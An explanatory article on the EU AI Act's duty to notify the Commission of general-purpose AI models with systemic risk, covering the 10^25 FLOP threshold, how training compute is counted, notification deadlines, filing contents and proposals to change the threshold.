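# The EU AI Act's duty to notify the Commission of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

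## What the notification duty is and the terms it rests on

Article 52(1) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) requires a company that builds a very large general-purpose AI model to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The company must do so "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets a certain condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. At present, the condition depends in practice on the amount of computation used in training. If training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), the Act presumes that the model is as capable as the most advanced models in existence, and the company must notify the Commission.

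The legal term for such a model is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model for short. Companies with a systemic-risk model have to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the subject. The notification requires much less. Its main use is to inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, that the model exists.

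### A product law with a chapter on models

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, follows the pattern of EU product-safety law. *Article 3* defines terms such as importer, distributor, CE marking, recall and withdrawal, which the EU's rules on toys and machinery also use. Product-safety law ties a maker's duties to the moment a product reaches the market or its first user.

The Commission's 2021 proposal was written for AI systems, meaning software that people can use, and classified them by the risk of their use. Software that ranks job applicants' CVs, for example, is high-risk because of what employers do with it. A model is a component that needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system, and a large language model has no single use by which to classify it. During negotiations, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament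 added a separate chapter for general-purpose models. The resulting law regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Chapter V, which contains the notification duty, also takes its trigger, placing on the market, from product law. Article 2(1)(a), on the Act's scope, covers companies "placing on the market or putting into service" AI systems, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, shows this wording.

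### The terms

Under Article 3(63), a *general-purpose AI model* shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems or applications. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. It gives no numerical threshold for deciding whether a model qualifies, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025; "the Guidelines") supply one. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

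The Commission chose 10^23 operations because training a model with one billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on a large amount of data typically takes about that many, and a recital of the Act treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality. The criterion is only indicative, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model even if it took 10^24 operations to train. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it turns out to be broadly competent.

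A *floating-point operation* (FLOP) is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers that the computer stores in a form of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these operations, not the number performed per second. It typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a model with ten times the parameters of another and ten times the training data needs roughly a hundred times the compute. That is also the ratio between 10^23 FLOPs, at which a model starts to look general-purpose, and 10^25, at which the presumption of systemic risk begins. The 10^25 threshold applies to *cumulative training compute*, which includes more than the main training run and has its own counting rules.

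*High-impact capabilities* are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission accepts in the Guidelines that this standard will rise as models improve, and does not tie it to a fixed level of performance.

*Systemic risk* is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model. When enforcement began in August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gave the examples of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.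 Because the risk is tied to high-impact capabilities, whether a model belongs to the class depends mostly on how capable it is, and nobody needs to show that it has done any harm.

A *provider* is anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, whether paid or free. *Placing on the market* means making the model available on the EU market for the first time, and *making available* means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity. A company can make a model available by offering it as a download or through an API, which lets customers' software call the model. Providers can be based anywhere, so a Californian developer that sells access in the EU is included.

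Article 52 puts the duty to notify on "the relevant provider". The article never mentions the market, but the term "provider" makes it part of the duty. A company can also bring an AI system under the Act by *putting it into service*, which includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. The Act has no matching phrase for models.

### Two routes into the class

Article 51 sets out two ways for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The Act left it to the Commission to specify those tools. In the meantime, under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (the threshold).

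Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission decides that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The Commission considers criteria listed in an annex, including the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. This decision is called a *designation*, and it can apply to models below the threshold.

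The notification duty applies only to the capability route, because Article 52(1) refers expressly to the condition in Article 51(1)(a). This makes sense, since the Commission already knows about any model it designates.

Article 52(1), as worded, would require a provider to notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, however little compute went into it. The Commission reads the duty more narrowly in the Guidelines. Until it adopts further benchmarks or indicators, it recognises only compute as a trigger, either through the threshold or through a separate rule for companies that heavily modify another company's model. On this reading, a developer that matched the best models with, say, 8 x 10^24 FLOP would not have to notify. The Commission would have to learn of the model some other way and then designate it.

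### Why compute, and why 10^25

*Recital 111* of the AI Act describes cumulative training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" at the time the Act entered into force. The European Commission's Guidelines also call training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. The Commission argues that it is nonetheless practical, because it combines model size and dataset size into one number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

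Compute also suits early notification better than benchmark scores do, because a developer has to plan and reserve it before a large training run begins. Benchmark scores for the finished model do not exist at that point, and according to Recital 111, people may understand the full range of a model's abilities better only after it is on the market.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) traces the figure to 2023, when the Council and the Parliament were still negotiating the Act. Recital 111 presents it as an "initial threshold", to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. Article 51(3) gives the Commission the power and the task of adjusting it through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months.

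By spring 2026 the threshold of 10^25 FLOP looked outdated. Bertuzzi reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months, that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that the Commission had not committed to one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, though this is a second-hand account of an internal note. High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, but the threshold is fixed, so the presumption covers more and more models that are far less capable than the most advanced ones. This changes little for the most advanced developers, whose newest models, released or unreleased, are very likely above 10^25 FLOP. If the Commission does not hear of one of those models, the level of the threshold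 is unlikely to be the reason.

### Dates, and the amendment of 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Chapter V, including the duty to notify, has applied since 2 August 2025. The original timetable, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces, set a later date for Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose models.

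For a year, the duty existed but the Commission could not enforce it. During that time, the AI Office received information from providers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, which remain its preferred first step. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can also demand information and access to models, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

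Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The absence of a notification for such a model at the end of 2026 therefore does not prove a breach.

The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for those inside regulated products, to August 2028, but it did not change the notification duty. The amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) skip from Article 50 to Article 56, and Articles 51 and 52 read the same in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 as they did in 2024. The threshold is still 10^25, and the dates for general-purpose models are also unchanged.

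### Which texts bind

Anyone who wants to know what a provider must do will meet four kinds of text, and they do not carry the same weight.

The articles of the Act are binding law in every member state. The recitals, the numbered paragraphs of reasoning that precede the articles, are not binding by themselves. The introduction to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that courts and regulators use recitals to interpret the articles. This matters for Article 52 because the Act explains in a recital how a provider can know in advance that its model will pass the threshold.

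The Guidelines do not bind providers. The European Commission states in them that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that it will base its enforcement on its own reading. Since the Commission alone enforces Chapter V, its reading prevails in practice until a case reaches the Court, and a provider that acts on a different one risks enforcement. The Commission has promised to update the Guidelines as technology and markets develop, but as of May 2026 its page for them still offered only the version of 18 July 2025.

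The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55, which cover documentation, copyright and the management of systemic risk. Companies that do not sign have to show compliance by other adequate means. The Code does not cover the duty to notify in Article 52, so signing does not fulfil that duty, which applies to signatories and non-signatories alike.

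### A filing before release

The two-week notification period can begin before training has finished. The Commission expects a provider to estimate its compute before the main training run starts, and to notify if the estimate passes the threshold. The model may then not reach customers for months. In those months, and sometimes for much longer, the company's own staff may be the only people who use it, perhaps to write software or do research on the next model.

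On paper, this gives regulators a view into the company before the public has one. But the filing concerns the compute used in training, while the duty falls on a "provider", which the Act defines in terms of the market. Lawyers disagree on whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, limits the Act to models on the EU market, whereas Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that models kept in-house are out of scope. Even when a company notifies months before a release, it is unclear whether the filing shows regulators anything about what the company is already doing with the model.

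## How training compute is counted against the threshold

The Commission currently treats compute as the only trigger for notification, so how a company counts its compute can determine whether it notifies the Commission of a model. The Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP but gives no method for measuring compute. An annex to the Commission's Guidelines explains what to include in the total and describes two ways to estimate it.

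### Counting from the chips

A company that knows what hardware it will use can apply the annex's hardware-based formula:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips, L is how long they run, in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the fraction of that peak speed that the chips achieve on average. In practice it is well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data.

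Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The European Commission uses a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations per second, for the H100 in one of its examples. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 operations per second, or about 4 × 10^18. It reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations after about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

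The result depends heavily on utilisation. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI training, assumes utilisation of 20% to 60%, based on past training runs. The same cluster would need 59 days at 20% utilisation and 20 days at 60%. A company can measure its utilisation only once training is under way, so it has to predict the figure before the run.

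If the number of chips changes during training, the company applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, but chips perform less precise ones faster. An H100's peak speed roughly doubles, to 1,979 TFLOP/s, when it uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. At the same 40% utilisation, the cluster would then reach the threshold in about 15 days.

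### Counting from the model's design

The architecture-based approach starts from the model. In a forward pass, a neural network turns an input into a prediction. In a backward pass, the training software works out how to adjust each parameter to improve that prediction. The number of passes multiplied by the operations in one full pass, forward and backward, gives the training compute. For large language models of the dense transformer type, there is a shortcut:

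C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model is trained on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token: two in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four in the backward pass. D includes repeats, so one model in the annex that was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times has a D of about 10 trillion.

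A "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so the shortcut would greatly overestimate their training compute if P were the full parameter count. Developers of these models have to count the operations actually performed.

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. The annex includes a model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and one with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because it was trained on eleven times as much text.

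Providers may use either approach, or any other method, as long as they document their assumptions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended requiring both, because a large gap between the two figures would suggest a mistake or a false report. The Commission did not adopt this recommendation in the Guidelines. The count rests largely on the provider's own records because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no compute-based regime has an independent technical way to check that reported figures are accurate or that companies have disclosed all their training runs.

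### What goes into the total

The main training run, or pre-training, is usually the largest item in the total, but not the only one. The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes:

- **Pre-training and fine-tuning.** Any computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters counts. That wording also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces what worked.
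- **Non-public synthetic data.** If a company uses an AI model to write training text and keeps that text private, the compute spent on writing it counts. So does the compute spent on text that the company later throws away. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10.
- **Merged or inherited weights.** A model's weights are the learned values of its parameters. If a company combines the weights of several models, or starts from those of an existing model, it includes the compute that went into training them.

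Providers need not count:

- **Evaluations and red-teaming** (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), since these measure the model without improving it.
- **Research that helps only through what people learn from it.** Examples are exploratory projects that lead to better training techniques, and failed experiments in generating data.
- **The training of auxiliary models**, such as reward models, which score the main model's answers during reinforcement learning.
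- **The training of a "parent" model used in distillation**, where a company trains one model on the outputs of another.
- **Synthetic data that is publicly accessible**, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.
- **Recomputation to save memory**, where chips repeat a calculation because storing its result would take too much space.

Some of these exclusions are hard to apply in practice. The exclusion for reward models covers the compute used to train them but does not mention the compute used to run them, which can be substantial in reinforcement learning and which the general rule would seem to include. The research exclusion is limited to lessons "learnt by humans", so it is unclear whether it would apply if an AI model ran the experiments and used the results to improve the next training run without a person in between.

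Compute used after release can also count towards the threshold. Recital 111 refers to activities "prior to deployment", but the Commission wants providers to monitor compute throughout a model's life and treats later training by the same provider as part of the same model. A model released just below the threshold could therefore cross it with an update.

A narrower measure applies to the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. It counts only compute that directly changes the model's parameters, so it excludes compute used to generate synthetic data.

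### A model near the line

Smaller items in the count can decide whether a model reaches the threshold. For example, a hypothetical company plans Model A, a dense transformer with 70 billion parameters, and trains it on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6 · P · D formula, pre-training takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. The cluster of 10,000 H100s would finish it in about 18 days.

Some of the training text is synthetic. The company used an in-house model with 400 billion parameters to generate 3 trillion tokens, kept the best third and published none of the text. Generating text requires only forward passes, which take two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, including the two-thirds used to generate the discarded text. Reinforcement learning adds another 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

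| Stage | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Synthetic data | 2 × 400 billion × 3 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | assumed | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1.07 × 10^25 |

Model A is 7% above the threshold, although pre-training accounts for less than 60% of its compute. If the company planned the reinforcement learning from the start, its first estimate should include that compute, and the company has to notify the Commission. If it decided on the reinforcement learning later, its first estimate would have been 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

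The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For Model A's reported 8.7 × 10^24, that gives a range from 6.1 × 10^24 to 1.13 × 10^25, so the true total could be above the threshold even if the provider estimated carefully and in good faith.

The Guidelines compare the provider's estimate itself with the threshold, and do not tell a provider to notify just because the top of its range is above 10^25. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold should closely monitor its actual and expected compute, and notify if it finds that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. However, the Guidelines say that notification may be due once a provider can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. A provider with an estimate of 9.8 × 10^24 would have trouble arguing that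 its model was not reasonably likely to do so.

A 30% error could change whether a model is counted as exceeding the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations only if the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. A model estimated at fifty times the threshold would still exceed it.

### What distillation leaves out

The largest omission from Model A's total is the compute used to train the model that generated its synthetic data. If that 400-billion-parameter model had been trained on 40 trillion tokens, its training would have taken 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about nine times as much as everything in the table. None of that compute counts towards Model A, because the larger model served as a parent in distillation. Of the larger model's compute, only the 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate text counts.

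There is a good case for the rule that a large model's training compute does not count towards a smaller model distilled from it. The threshold is meant to approximate what a model can do, and a small distilled model usually cannot do everything the larger one can. Companies routinely distil small, cheap models from large ones. If the large model's compute counted, a model small enough to run on a phone could be classed as one of the most advanced in the world, and its developer would have to justify an exception.

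Distillation can make a model much more capable than would be expected from its own training compute, which weakens the link between compute and capability that the threshold depends on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation among the techniques companies could use to get around compute thresholds. Erben and colleagues warned more generally that every definition of cumulative compute creates an incentive to design training that meets the letter of the rule while avoiding its purpose.

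A company could also use the exclusion for public data to get below the threshold. If the company behind Model A published its 3 trillion synthetic tokens, it could leave out the 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP spent on them. The total would fall to 8.3 × 10^24, and the company would no longer have to notify on the basis of compute. Publishing the tokens would also give competitors an expensive dataset, so this is probably an unattractive way to avoid a short filing.

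The distillation rule has a more serious consequence for models that stay inside a company. The parent's own count, 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is far above the threshold, so the company has to notify if it offers the parent to customers in the EU. But if it keeps the parent for its own use and releases only the child, the child's count excludes the compute used to train the parent. Without the reinforcement learning, Model A would also be below the threshold. The company could then have a product on the market that requires no notification, while using a much more capable model whose status depends on whether the Act covers models kept in-house.

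The Guidelines' rule on what counts as the same model does not close this gap. The European Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and it names distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. A distilled child would share its parent's classification if it were a later stage of the parent, but Model A had a large pre-training run of its own. Treating distilled children as later stages of their parents would also leave the distillation exclusion with little effect, since the exclusion assumes that a parent and its child can be different models.

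### Running a model does not count

The total also excludes the compute used to run a finished model, known as inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found that all of them impose duties based on training compute and none based on inference compute.

Model A uses about 140 billion floating-point operations (FLOP) to generate each token, two for each of its 70 billion parameters. If the company's own staff and software used it to generate 100 trillion tokens, that would take 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the model's entire training. This compute would not be added to Model A's total. If the company trained another model on the text, the compute used to generate the text would count towards that model's total, provided that the text was not public.

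The threshold counts training compute, which limits what it can show about internal use. A company reports the same number to the Commission whether it runs one copy of a model for a few researchers or many thousands of copies around the clock. Inference also affects capability, since many models give better answers when they use more computation on a problem. Erben and colleagues named this as one reason the relationship between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened.

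### When another company modifies the model

The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model. The European Commission considers the company a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

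Suppose a model with systemic risk was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that uses more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it becomes the provider of the modified model. The Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the company has to notify even if the modification alone took well under 10^25 FLOP.

Often the modifier does not know how much compute went into the original model and cannot estimate it. In that case, the modifier uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not.

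The Commission chose a relative limit because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same text. A fixed limit would treat the same modification differently depending on the size of the model. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might reach a third of the original model's training compute, and described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

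The one-third rule can leave a model with no one required to report it. For example, if one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. But the modification used only 22% of the original compute, less than one-third, so the second company normally does not become a provider, and the Guidelines do not attribute its compute to the first company. The Commission could still step in if the modification changed the model significantly, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

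When a company modifies its own model, the Commission regards the result as the same model, however much compute the company adds after the large pre-training run. This suggests that a company that has already notified the Commission of a model need not do so again if it goes on to train the model intensively for its own research. Regulators may therefore know about a model without learning through this duty how much further the company has developed it.

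### How many models exceed the threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it could not rule out. The list includes OpenAI's GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10^25, and two models from the French company Mistral, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25. It covers releases only up to mid-2025, so the number at the end of 2026 is certainly higher.

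Many of these outside estimates are rough. When developers do not disclose enough detail, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models whose compute Epoch knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, well above the 30% error the Commission accepts from providers. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model close to the threshold, such as Mistral's smaller one, is above or below it.

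The largest training runs passed the threshold some time ago. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about fifty times the threshold. The compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed even 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. The figure for 2027 ranged from 10 to 80 depending on assumptions about investment and the number of developers. Neither the projection nor the list of 33 includes models that companies never reveal. Epoch thinks the largest models at any given time are likely to be publicly known, though often only some time after training.

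### Proposals to change it

Erben and colleagues proposed raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argued that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. If Epoch's projection is right, a threshold of 10^26 would be too low for that purpose by the start of 2027. It would still exclude the 400-billion-parameter parent in the example above.

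A single increase would soon be out of date, so the study also recommended reviewing the threshold twice a year. As another option, it described tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of that run's compute. With Grok 4 as the reference, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The threshold may also need to be lowered as training methods improve, because developers can then reach the same capabilities with less compute, and increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. If regulators want to see the most advanced models first, the threshold has to rise with those models, but it has to fall if the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of capability. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which fits the first aim better.

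The study is one of six that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre released in October 2025, and it does not represent the Commission's position. Another of the six proposed using a model's reach, the number of people who use it, as an indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Reach would help identify widely used products that need little compute. It would not help with an unreleased model, which may have only a few hundred users.

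Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, both Mistral models on Epoch's list would fall outside the presumption. Bertuzzi also reported that the Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

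An official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said that the threshold should change over time and that capability benchmarks should supplement it. The official pointed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had shown that a company can reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Benchmarks would help with cases that the counting rules miss, such as a distilled model that performs far better than expected for its compute.

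The Commission has not yet adopted either change. LexisNexis reported that an internal note listed a threshold review among the priorities for 2026 but lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk.

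## When the two weeks start and what the provider must send

A company's two weeks to notify the Commission can start when its model meets the training compute threshold, or earlier, when "it becomes known that it will be met". These moments can be months apart. Under the Commission's interpretation, the two weeks start at the earlier one, which for most large models comes before training begins.

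### Reading the deadline

Article 52(1) requires providers to notify the Commission "without delay" and sets two weeks as the maximum, so a provider that could easily file on the second day should not wait until the fourteenth. The Commission describes the deadline more loosely in an FAQ for companies, writing only that the provider "has two weeks to notify". A company that files on the last day will therefore probably face no objection. But if the Commission did ask about the delay, the company would struggle to justify it, because the notification needs only one figure and a description of the method.

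The requirement "is met" during training, when the model's cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The company can date this from its own records.

The moment when something "becomes known" is harder to date, because the article does not specify who has to know. The engineers who plan a training run may know its size long before the company's lawyers do. In the Guidelines, the European Commission asks what the provider "can reasonably foresee", so a company could not gain time by not telling its lawyers.

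The Commission's test is also wider than the wording of the Act. The Act's word "will" implies near certainty that a model will meet the threshold, but the Commission may expect a filing once that is reasonably likely. A provider could argue before the Court of Justice that the Act requires more certainty than the Commission does, but winning would achieve little because it would only postpone a short filing.

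According to Recital 112, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a provider can tell before training is complete whether a general-purpose model will pass the threshold, because training "takes considerable planning", including "the upfront allocation of compute resources". The Commission bases its rule about early estimates on this recital, reasoning that this planning and allocation happen before the large pre-training run starts.

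This was new in the final Guidelines. The Commission's consultation draft did not cover notification in detail, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts.

### From the estimate to the filing

A provider must notify the Commission if its first estimate is above the threshold, and keep monitoring if it is below. The Commission says the estimate must be made by the start of the large training run, but doesn't say how early. A provider might try to delay the deadline by waiting until the day before training to do the calculation, but this is risky because it is also judged on what it could reasonably foresee.

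Suppose a company reserves 10,000 H100 chips for 90 days to train a single model. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly three times the threshold. Anyone who knew about the reservation could calculate this on the day it was made.

A reservation is weaker evidence if the company has not decided how to use the chips. Developers often rent or build a cluster for several years and divide it among many projects. Such a company knows it could exceed the threshold but does not yet know of a particular model that will. The two weeks most plausibly start when it assigns enough of the cluster to one training run to exceed the threshold.

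### Two calendars

Two hypothetical models with the same release date, 1 October, show how far apart the deadlines can be.

Model A is the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section's compute calculation. Before training, the company estimated 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so it did not have to notify the Commission. It finished pre-training at the end of May. On 10 July, its management approved a large reinforcement-learning run that was not in the original plan, which raised the expected total to 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. The company has to notify the Commission by 24 July.

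Model B is larger. Its developer planned from the start to use 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP and allocated the compute on 10 January, so the notification is due by 24 January. The training run starts on 1 February. Assuming for simplicity that all the compute goes into pre-training, the run takes about 88 days on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation and ends in late April.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the large run | 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
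| Company knows that the model will pass the threshold | 10 July | 10 January |
| Last day to notify | 24 July | 24 January |
| Total passes 10^25 FLOP | 4 August | 2 March |
| Release | 1 October | 1 October |
| From the deadline to release | nearly ten weeks | just over eight months |

The date of 4 August assumes that Model A's reinforcement learning starts on 1 August, on a cluster of the same size at the same utilisation. If the two weeks ran only from the actual crossing, the deadlines would be 18 August for Model A and 16 March for Model B. With the words "becomes known", the Commission therefore gets about three and a half extra weeks of notice in one case and about seven in the other.

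Model B's date is fairly firm, but Model A's is open to argument because companies rarely make large decisions in a single day. If the research team had proposed the extra run on 20 June and everyone expected management to agree, the model was arguably "reasonably likely" to pass the threshold from that day, and the notification would have been due on 4 July. A cautious company would count the two weeks from the date of the proposal.

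Both deadlines depend on events inside the company, such as a management decision or an entry in a compute schedule. An official who receives Model A's notification on 24 July cannot tell from the filing whether it is on time.

The European Commission's position is that the heavier duties, to assess and reduce systemic risk, start when the model actually meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which in practice means when it passes 10^25 FLOP. For Model B that is 2 March, more than five weeks after the last day to notify. It is less clear how these duties work while a model is still in development. The Commission had said in a Q&A on the Code that the AI Office would clarify this, but Orrick found no significant explanation in the Guidelines.

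### What the filing contains

Under Article 52(1), the notification must include "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". The wording fits an early filing badly, since Model B has met nothing in January. In the Guidelines, the European Commission resolves this by asking for the estimate. When compute is the trigger, the notification should cover in particular:

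- the amount of compute that triggered the duty, in FLOP and to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25;
- a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations it made where it lacked precise information.

Model A's provider would report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It would also explain how it calculated the compute for each stage, for instance that it estimated reinforcement learning compute from the number of chips and hours. Two significant figures are enough for an estimate that may be off by 30%. Near the threshold, though, rounding can hide whether the estimate exceeds it. A provider with an estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 would report 1.0 × 10^25, which is the threshold itself.

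The AI Office may learn more from the description of the method than from the total. A provider that calculates the total from its hardware will mention the number and type of its chips and the length of the run, which an official could use to estimate the size of the company's cluster. A provider that calculates it from the model's design will mention parameters and training tokens. But the Commission asks for the approach and does not expressly ask for every number used.

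Neither the Act nor the Guidelines requires an ordinary notification to cover what the model can do, how it performed in safety tests, who is using it and for what, or when the company plans to release it. Some of these omissions are unavoidable in an early filing, because nobody can test Model B in January. That reason does not apply to Model A, whose provider has had a pre-trained model since the end of May and knows by late July whether its own staff are using the model. Article 52(1) does not require the provider to report this, although it could do so in a sentence.

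A provider that wants to contest the classification has to send more. Article 52(2) allows it to argue in the notification that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. If it argues this on the ground that the model is not among the most advanced, it should include what it knows about the model's capabilities, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture and size, the training data and techniques, the tools the model is likely to use and the amount of text the model can process at once.

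The AI Office can expect the most detailed notifications from companies that consider their models unremarkable, because those companies can argue under Article 52(2) that their models do not present systemic risks. The developer of the world's most capable model has no plausible argument of that kind, so it can send only the training compute figure and the method used to estimate it.

Providers must submit the notification through EU SEND, a platform for confidential documents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They also use it to submit serious incident reports and the much longer documents due under the Code. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists a dedicated email address for providers that need to notify and mentions that the AI Office has practical guidance.

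The AI Office may use that guidance to ask for further details. The Commission introduced its two items with the words "in particular", so the list is open. But Article 52(1) limits what the AI Office can insist on to information necessary to show that the model meets the requirement. A question about the planned release date or current internal use would be useful to officials and easy for companies to answer, but it would be hard to defend as necessary to prove how much compute was used.

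### One model, many versions

How often a company must notify the Commission depends on what counts as a new model. Article 52(1) requires a notification for "a general-purpose AI model", but developers release many versions, some under new names and some under old ones.

The Commission treats all of a provider's later versions of a model as the same model because its Guidelines define a model's *lifecycle* broadly. The lifecycle begins when the large pre-training run starts. This is the foundational run, which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities, and smaller experimental runs may come before that run. The lifecycle also includes later work that others do on the provider's behalf.

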